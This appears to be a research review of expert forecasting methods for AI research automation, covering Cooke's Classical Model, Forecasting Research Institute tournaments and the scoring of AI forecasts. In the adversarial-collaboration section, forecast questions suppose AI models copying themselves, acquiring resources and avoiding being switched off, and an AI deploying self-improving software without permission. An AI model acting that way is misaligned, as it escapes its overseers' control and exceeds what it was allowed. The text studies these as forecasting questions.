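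The split into halves comes from *Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008). The largest test, in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020), covers 530 experts and 580 seed questions. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, the probability of 42 or more wins in 49 studies would be about two in ten million.

A win here means a higher product of calibration and information, and performance weighting won by gaining information while losing some calibration. In the 33 studies, the performance-weighted combination scored about three quarters as high as the equal-weight one on calibration on the held-back questions, and about twice as high on information. In the 49 studies, the average calibration scores were 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so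 0.43 is respectable. But when a study has ten seed questions, holding back 20% leaves only two for each test. Two questions give very little evidence of overconfidence, while narrow answers still earn full credit for information. Someone planning for a dangerous outcome might reasonably prefer the wider distribution that equal weighting gives.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just noise. They shuffled the answers to each question among a panel's members, so that each imaginary expert had answers from many real ones, and repeated this 1,000 times per panel. If some experts are consistently better, shuffling should lower the panel's average calibration score, because it mixes their answers with worse ones. The real average was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled averages in 20 of the 49 panels, when chance would produce two or three. This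 is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at questions like the seeds, but it can't show that they are also better at other kinds of questions.

It also doesn't show that ten or twenty questions can identify the best expert. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts received any weight in any of these sets, and seven of them received anywhere from none to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. As they say, the evidence supports the weighting method but not any particular set of weights.

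For people who only want a single best number, most of the benefit comes from asking experts how uncertain they are. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200 whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance. Across 570 such predictions, the typical error of the equal-weight distribution's median was about 32% smaller than that of the average of the experts' medians. Performance weights raised the improvement to 39%, but that small extra gain was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

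### What the score rewards

Clemen also asked whether the Classical Model gives experts a reason to be honest about each question. It does so only on average, because the score depends on how many true values fall in each bin over the whole set. An expert who suspects that her first few intervals were too narrow could compensate by making later ones wider than she believes they should be. Cooke proved that experts do best in the long run by being honest, as the number of independent questions grows, but ten questions are too few for that proof to apply.

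An alternative is to score each answer separately and add up the scores, as with the Brier score. Cooke thinks such scores are unfit for weighting experts because they can favor a forecaster whose probabilities are badly wrong. In Cooke's example, two weather forecasters each give 1,000 forecasts, 100 at each of ten probabilities from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 of the 100 days given a 5% chance, 15 of the days given 15%, and so on. For the second, it never rains on the days given less than 50% and always rains on the days given more. The first has a Brier score of about 0.17 and the second has about 0.08, where lower is better.

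That forecaster's probabilities are wrong, but anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would do better with them, because they were always above 50% for the days it rained. They would also be easy to correct by moving them towards 0 and 100%. Calibration and the ability to tell cases apart are therefore different skills. The Classical Model puts calibration first, which suits an engineer who needs a reliable margin for error, but people need both skills in the dispute about research automation.

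### Seed questions for research automation

The Classical Model depends on the assumption that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. This assumption often fails when the two sets of questions are too different. Cooke and Goossens cite research in which performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance on questions in an expert's own field. They suggest that organisers ask whether an expert who gave overconfident, inaccurate answers to the seed questions should have as much influence on the target questions as one who did well.

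Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by subject and by whether the answer exists yet. They prefer predictions on the same subject as the target questions, and treat questions about past results on a neighbouring subject as a last resort. If the target question is how much a model with a given benchmark score would speed up AI research, the four kinds might look like this:

| | The answer will arrive soon | The answer exists but is not public |
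|---|---|---|
| Same subject | The uplift in a company trial that ends next month | The uplift in a finished, unpublished trial |
| Neighbouring subject | The next leading model's time horizon | An unpublished benchmark result for an existing model |

Forecasts of benchmark results are by far the easiest to collect. An organiser could write 15 questions in an afternoon (Hanea and Nane recommend at least that many) and score the answers within a few months. But these forecasts mainly test whether an expert can extend a trend and judge how far the next result might depart from it. An expert could be excellent at that and poor at judging what the results mean for research automation, or the reverse. Judging what they mean requires knowing how researchers spend their time, how test tasks differ from their work and what would slow them down once coding was fast.

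Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating the dependence between those quantities. Judging what a benchmark score implies about research requires estimating dependence, so weighting experts by their benchmark forecasts could even favour the wrong people. Two studies are limited evidence, but they are a good reason to use seed questions that resemble the target question.

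Toxicologists face a similar problem, because they can't poison people to measure the effect of a dose. Cooke and Goossens point out that toxicologists can use measurements in other species. For AI, the equivalent would be earlier cases where somebody measured both a model's score and its effect on real work. The organisers could give the experts a model's results on coding benchmarks and ask what share of its code the maintainers of a software project accepted, or how much time the model saved the staff of a particular company. Each question would require the experts to infer an effect from a score, as the target question does.

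These questions would be hard to obtain. Experts mustn't know the answers, so the organisers would need unpublished results, and most of those belong to the AI companies. Researchers at a company might already know its results, which would make them look better at forecasting than they are. The organisers would therefore need results from several companies, and would have to score each researcher only on results from companies other than their own. Experts could also look up older results or use an AI model to find them. When seed questions concern the past and the panel meets remotely, Hanea and Nane advise having experts answer the questions in a live session with the facilitator.

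The usual version of the Classical Model only handles quantities, but the central dispute is often about a probability, such as the chance of research automation if AI reaches a benchmark level. Cooke proposed another version for events, but people have rarely used it, and it needs many more seed questions. A panel could instead ask for the uplift at a given time horizon, a quantity that experts can estimate with percentiles.

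### When one surprise moves every answer

The calibration score also assumes that the seed questions are independent, and AI benchmarks clearly aren't. Suppose a panel predicts ten benchmark results for next spring, and then a new training method raises most of them. For a typical expert, none of the true values might fall below her 5th percentile, one between her 5th and 50th, five between her 50th and 95th, and four above her 95th. Her calibration score would then be about 0.002, the same as if she had been badly wrong on four unrelated questions, though she may only have failed to foresee one discovery.

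In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) replaces N in the test statistic with a smaller effective number of questions, because related questions contain less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If the ten benchmark results contained only as much evidence as five independent ones, the expert's statistic would halve and her score would rise from 0.002 to about 0.06. Existing software for the Classical Model has a setting that makes this adjustment, but analysts had no principled way to choose its value.

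In Calleo's simulations, the ordinary score should have fallen below 0.05 for 5% of perfectly calibrated experts. When the questions were strongly related, it did so for 14% of them with ten questions and 68% with 100. Adding questions made the problem worse because the score treated each repeat of the same surprise as new evidence against the expert. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least ρ, the effective number of questions stays below about 3.7/ρ, however many the organisers ask. With a correlation of 0.25, a thousand benchmark forecasts would count as fewer than 15 independent ones.

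Calleo then estimated the dependence in three real panels, on political violence, on terrorism and conflict, and on oil and economic growth. Each panel's 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only about 11 to 13 independent ones. These estimates depend on which questions are assumed to be related, and for the political violence panel they ranged from about 8 to 15 out of 21. After the correction, one expert's score on the terrorism panel rose from 0.015 to 0.079, but it stayed below 0.05 under other reasonable assumptions.

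The ordinary score penalises calibrated generalists most. They know less about each question than a specialist, so more of their error comes from factors that shift all the answers together. On an AI panel, people who honestly gave wide intervals could get less weight because they failed to foresee one breakthrough.

In the simulations, forecasts using corrected scores were about as accurate as those using ordinary ones, or slightly less, because a score that penalises everyone too harshly still penalises the worst experts most. The cut-off made more difference. On new questions, weights without an optimised cut-off had errors 13% to 19% lower than equal weights, while weights with one, which went almost entirely to one or two experts, had little or no advantage. Calleo's findings also cast some doubt on the earlier out-of-sample record. If a random split puts related questions on both sides,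 an expert who happened to foresee their common cause will look good on both. A fairer test would keep related questions on the same side.

A panel on AI should therefore use seed questions whose answers have different causes. Questions about ten coding benchmarks are less useful than a mix of questions about trial results, chip deliveries, the share of AI-written code that needs repair, and the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. Organisers should also record which questions share a model, company or date, so that they can later estimate the effective number of independent questions.

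If everyone on the panel underestimates next spring's results, they may all be too sceptical about AI, or something unusual may have happened that year. One set of answers isn't enough to tell which. New seed questions the following year would help, since a sceptical panel would probably guess too low again. Until a panel has that kind of record on questions that link scores to effects, equal weights are the safer choice for its main forecast. The organisers can publish a performance-weighted version beside it, without a cut-off, so that readers can look up which experts caused any large difference between the two and what they said.

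## Do opponents converge when they argue or see the same evidence?

Performance weights can improve a panel's forecast without changing anyone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested three times whether opponents converge, as many people expect, when they argue for long enough or see the same evidence. It paid superforecasters and experts to persuade one another in a large tournament, asked two small groups with opposing views to find the source of their disagreement, and showed forecasters the result of an experiment they had tried to predict. Argument changed the forecasts very little. The experimental result brought forecasters closer together, but it changed their views on the larger risk less than their views on what the experiment had measured.

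None of these exercises was about research automation. But the tournament and the small groups dealt with the risk that AI will cause human extinction, on which opinions differ enormously, and the experiment tested whether models with high benchmark scores help people do real work.

### Four months of persuasion

From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chances that AI, nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats would cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. The tournament had four stages, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes as a way to reward persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then in mixed teams. Finally,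 each team read another team's summary of its reasoning.

The organisers could not check forecasts about 2100 in 2022, so they offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

The two groups differed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. After four months of debate, the experts' extinction estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Even among the most active participants, few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting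 Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

The forecasters who were most and least worried about AI disagreed about 2100 but gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-run questions. Track records couldn't settle the argument, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

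Ideal reasoners would treat a well-informed opponent's disagreement as evidence, so Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement puzzling if participants reasoned that way. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when they don't risk early embarrassment over a wrong forecast. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. That fits their explanation, but it would also happen if these people sincerely expected the danger to arrive late.

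Participants who commented on the institute's announcement had more ordinary explanations. One, who had a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waited more than a week for replies, by which time the participant had forgotten the arguments. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated subjects, and a third wondered whether team identities had made people stubborn. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never been properly exposed to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them.

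### Two groups look for their cruxes

The institute designed its next exercise with these complaints in mind. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical of the risk from AI and 11 concerned about it, and asked them to find the cruxes of their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

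Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. Both had to summarise the other's view and suggest cruxes. Moderators from the institute ran about 35 of these calls. The sceptics also read a set of essays arguing that AI is dangerous, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

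| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work over eight weeks | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of estimates at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The sceptics' arguments caused little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often animal species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from extinction to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

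Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists for the opposing side closely matched the ones their opponents wrote. For example, both groups named the difficulty of killing everyone as a leading sceptical argument. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that reaching it might take longer than eight weeks.

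The search for cruxes produced about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these, then about an hour on each of four more carefully worded questions. The researchers ranked the questions with the measures used for conditional trees. The best question for bringing opponents' views closer together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

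Rosenberg and colleagues work through the numbers for a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance that METR finds these abilities | Catastrophe risk today | Risk if METR finds them | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Blake and Yael are 22.7 percentage points apart today. They would be about 30 points apart if METR found the abilities and 19 points apart if it didn't. If they settle on a compromise probability of 22% for the finding, their expected gap is about 21.7 points, so one of the best questions from eight weeks of work would close about one point of it. (On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, the reduction is 5.35%.)

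Even that one point depends on whose probability is right. If Yael's 31.5% is correct, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. If Blake's 15% is correct, it falls to about 20.9. Their forecasts move closer only if METR finds nothing, and then nearly all the change is in Yael's. This was true of the groups as well. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, if METR found the abilities, but gave that only a 1% chance.

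Two other questions were closely related to research automation. One was whether an AI would write, unprompted, software that was better at writing AI software and deploy it without permission. The other was whether the computing power needed for the best performance in a major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. Participants tended to see such a drop as a sign that AI could improve itself.

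| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software | Concerned | 10% | 30% | 20.7% |
| | Sceptics | 2% | 0.21% | 0.10% |
| Hundredfold efficiency gain in a month | Concerned | 15% | 32% | 23.1% |
| | Sceptics | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people. Either event would double or triple the sceptics' median estimate but leave it at or below 0.3%. These sceptics could see AI begin to automate AI research and still be about as far from the concerned group as before. They might agree with that group about research automation and disagree only about whether it leads to extinction, so their low estimates don't show that they doubt automation.

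A question about AI coding was even less useful for reducing disagreement. The two groups gave similar chances of a "yes", 65% and 70%, and learning the answer would slightly widen the typical pair's disagreement. This is expected when people agree on how likely an event is but disagree on what it means.

### The differences that remained

Both groups expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for a date, the median sceptic answered 2450 and the median concerned participant 2045. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and delays in putting AI to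 use. They also doubted that an AI would develop goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years than for the period before 2100. Over a thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse. Before 2100, the figures were 35% and 7.6%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, and an organiser who asked only about 2100 would miss how far the sceptics shared the worry.

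Other differences had little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and thought extinction would require a long chain of things to go wrong. The concerned group looked to what has happened to less intelligent species when more intelligent ones arrived, and thought humanity would survive only if a long chain of things went right. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

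The sceptics and the concerned group also trusted different people. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while for the concerned group it was whether five named AI safety researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their estimate at all if those researchers had become less worried. Learning whether they had would have widened the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%.

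Some events divided people within each group. Ten participants thought that world economic growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control AI.

The exercise also gives an early reason to doubt that people update as they say they will. Concerned participants often said that specific new policies would barely affect their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates within weeks because policymakers were paying more attention. Their conditional forecasts could also change with more thought. After ten minutes considering a scenario in which AI kills people in two separate incidents, the second larger than the first, the median concerned participant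 put the later risk of catastrophe at 37%. After about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Some had apparently concluded that such incidents would frighten governments into acting.

### Predicting a trial and seeing the result

The institute's third exercise asked forecasters about a question that would be resolved within months. In early 2025, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a model could also help a beginner in a real laboratory. To find out, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models, and counted how many completed three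 core tasks.

The institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before it was known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares their forecasts with what happened.

| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
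| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists did worst despite knowing the work best, perhaps because they underestimated how hard it is for a beginner. However, none of the differences between groups was statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from one noisy result. Among the 15 most accurate respondents across 12 questions, they found ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists.

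The trial's main result was uncertain too. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the paper on the trial, gives a p-value of 0.759 for the difference between the groups. The percentages correspond to about four successes among 77 people with language models and five among 76 without. A rough 95% interval for the success rate with models divided by the rate without runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The result clearly contradicted the typical forecast that 27% would succeed with a model's help, but it couldn't rule out that models doubled a very low success rate.

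The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the trial's result and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and Parry and colleagues report that the range of the middle half narrowed substantially.

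Forecasters agreed most closely on the quantity the trial had measured. When the institute asked what share of novices would succeed with newer models if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, the median answer was 7%, and the middle half of answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. For 2030, the median was 11%, and the middle half ran from 8% to 15%. Forecasters lowered their estimates of what novices could do much more than their estimates of the outbreak risk.

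The forecasters still thought the trial was relevant to the larger risk. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with a model and only 5% without one, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. They thought a fivefold effect in the laboratory would roughly double the risk outside it, because an outbreak also depends on many things the trial didn't measure.

### Arguments or data?

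The simplest explanation for the difference between the exercises is that the trial gave people new information. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that tournament participants exchanged millions of words, but nothing happened by the end of the tournament that could prove either side wrong about 2100. Someone who predicted a 40% success rate and then sees 5.2% has much less room to argue. The adversarial collaboration is consistent with this explanation, since the political reaction to GPT-4 changed the concerned group's estimates more than anything the sceptics told them.

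But the wet-lab study can't show how much of the narrowing came from the data. Forecasters saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts together, and no comparison group saw only one of them. Delphi panels often converge after seeing one another's answers, even without new evidence, so some forecasters may simply have moved towards the majority. The institute had also chosen participants in the adversarial collaboration for their opposing views, but not these forecasters. A fairer comparison would randomly assign forecasters to see the arguments, the data, both or neither.

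Whether opponents converge also depends on how close the evidence is to the final question. A result from a few months of laboratory work is strong evidence about the same work next year, weaker evidence about an outbreak in 2028, and very weak evidence about 2100. If an AI company ran a trial of uplift among its researchers, the two camps in the dispute about research automation would probably agree about uplift at that company, but they could still disagree about how much that uplift would speed up AI progress.

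### Who took part

None of the three groups was a random sample of experts. The tournament's organisers recruited volunteers through an open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which asked applicants about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the adversarial collaboration, recommended some of its concerned participants. Its sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament.

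This is a serious objection to treating the medians as the opinion of "the experts", or the gap between them as typical. It matters less to the question of whether opponents can persuade one another, though it could bias that result in either direction. People who volunteer to argue with strangers for months may be unusually open to persuasion, in which case ordinary experts would converge even less. But they may also volunteer because they already hold strong views, and then ordinary experts might converge more.

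The size of the gap may also depend on whether the organisers ask for percentages or odds. In a survey of the public, people who gave odds estimated the risk of extinction to be about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about such probabilities.

### The terms of a fair contest

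Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped run the tournament and the adversarial collaboration, has long promoted such collaborations in science. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan, Tetlock and colleagues, describes the method as one in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. The usual conditions, according to Rosenberg and colleagues, are that a neutral umpire oversees the process, that each side shows it can describe the other's view without caricature, and that both agree beforehand what data would move them towards the other's position.

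The exercise on AI risk met most of these conditions. It had moderators, and the participants could state each other's arguments and recorded what would change their minds as conditional forecasts. But it ended before anyone could run a test. The wet-lab study included a test and asked forecasters in advance how different results would affect their estimates. But opponents hadn't designed the trial together, so anyone who disliked the result could still blame the choice of tasks or the participants' inexperience.

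In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations what had made the projects work. The scholars advised choosing an opponent who is willing to learn, appointing an arbiter both sides trust, and writing down the methods and predictions before collecting data. They also recommended including junior researchers, who have less invested in the existing theories. Some teams agreed in advance to publish whichever side the results supported, and one arbiter analysed the data without knowing which participants had received which treatment.

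Even under these conditions, only about 34% of the scholars reported that beliefs had changed. Another 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated, often because each theory held in different circumstances. The true rate of persuasion may be lower, since everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a collaboration. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough.

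## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Researchers have scored several sets of AI forecasts, and forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks more often than they overestimated it. AI specialists were usually more accurate than generalists. But the scored questions are mostly about how capable AI will become or how much money it will earn, and they don't cover what a benchmark score implies about AI research. A good record on them is therefore a weak reason to trust one side's view of capability thresholds when neither can persuade the other.

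### The persuasion tournament, three years on

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 persuasion tournament had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

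Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The institute compared the probabilities each group had assigned to four results: the scores AI achieved on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts), and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
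|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecaster who spreads probability over many possible scores can't give much to any of them, so a low probability for the right answer isn't always a mistake. Comparing the groups is more informative. If the four results were independent, the experts would have given the whole set a probability about 65 times as high as the superforecasters did. But the same improvements in language models probably contributed to all four results. If the results count as a single piece of evidence, the experts' probability was only two to four times as high.

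The superforecasters were more accurate on climate technology, which both groups expected to improve faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Someone who expects most things to change slowly would do badly on AI and better on hydrogen, so groups with equal overall scores can still differ in how accurately they forecast AI.

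The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Individuals beat neither that rule nor one that assumed no change. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. A forecaster who always extends the trend can build an excellent record on such questions but would miss a feedback loop in AI research, which would break the trend.

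The institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views about catastrophe and extinction by 2100 were all close to zero. Accuracy on the questions resolved so far therefore gives no reason to prefer either the worried or the unworried participants. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

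### Earlier contests

Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of progress on AI benchmarks. According to Sarma and colleagues, Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, were the best calibrated. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. In the second year, machine-learning researchers became better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

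An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark performance but overestimated growth in computing power, measures of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. This fits a common view that AI does better on tests than people expect and has less effect on the world, though later results fit that view less well.

AI researchers' forecasts have sometimes been accurate and sometimes too cautious. A 2016 survey asked 352 researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 milestones, and several years later Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their predictions "just right" overall. A later forecast about mathematics was much less accurate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that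 each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one of the seven.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

In late 2024 and early 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict how far AI would progress by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were an unusual group of forecasters. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts with the actual results on five benchmarks related to AI research.

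| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

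These are good forecasts for a year in which scores rose so much. The largest miss was on Cybench, where some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability.

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that this score, announced in 2024, already beat the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that the earlier respondents' median was about 30 points too low and the later respondents' median about 10 points too high. Combining the two groups produced a forecast within one point of the result.

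Some of the results are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench figure comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasters were predicting scores on a somewhat different test.

Respondents did less well on questions about risk and the wider world. Four of these concerned the risk levels in OpenAI's 2023 safety framework.

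| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risk rises from low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises from medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy risk rises from low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion risk rises from medium to high | 40% | Cancelled, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
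| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On the three risk questions that resolved, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to show a lack of skill. They also depended on how OpenAI classified its own models, which may not match the models' effects. Epoch AI concludes from the second question that forecasters underestimated how much AI could help a beginner with biology. But forecasters expected AI to help novices in the laboratory trial much more than it did.

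The most striking error was in the revenue forecasts, which were too low. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it actually grew by a factor of about 4.8.

More than a third of those who answered each question also gave an 80% interval. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the result, with an average of 81%. For revenue, only 58% did. These figures suggest that respondents judged their uncertainty better for benchmarks than for revenue. They don't show that individual respondents were well calibrated about benchmarks, because they combine many people's answers to a handful of questions.

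### Why short and long timelines scored the same

Epoch AI also divided the respondents by when they expected machines to outperform people at every task. Those who expected this by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the five benchmarks (higher is better), and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. This difference is tiny, given that individual scores on the full leaderboard ran from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

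A year of results did not discredit any of these groups. The AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, tentatively concluded in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that AI was "naively" on track for 2030, because respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date was 2030. But the people with later dates had been about as accurate on the same benchmarks, so the same reasoning would support their dates too.

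A result favours one view over another only if the two views gave it different probabilities. A year of fast progress on benchmarks counts against people who expect research automation to come late because they think scores will rise slowly, but not against people who expect it to come late because they think high scores mean little for real work. Epoch AI says that Eli Lifland, who expects advanced AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who expects it to take decades, disagree largely about how much benchmark scores mean for real work. Erdil could therefore predict every benchmark score correctly and still expect research automation to take decades.

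The survey also had few participants who, like Erdil, think AI is several decades away from automating research. Since 90% of respondents expected machines to outperform people by 2040, most of the "long timelines" group expected it within about 15 years. The similar scores therefore show very little about people with Erdil's view.

Respondents predicted the RE-Bench result almost exactly, but Epoch AI warns that a high score on it doesn't show that AI could automate research. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports that forecasters in a pilot survey had already said they would learn little about acceleration from such a score.

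### LEAP's forecast for hard coding problems

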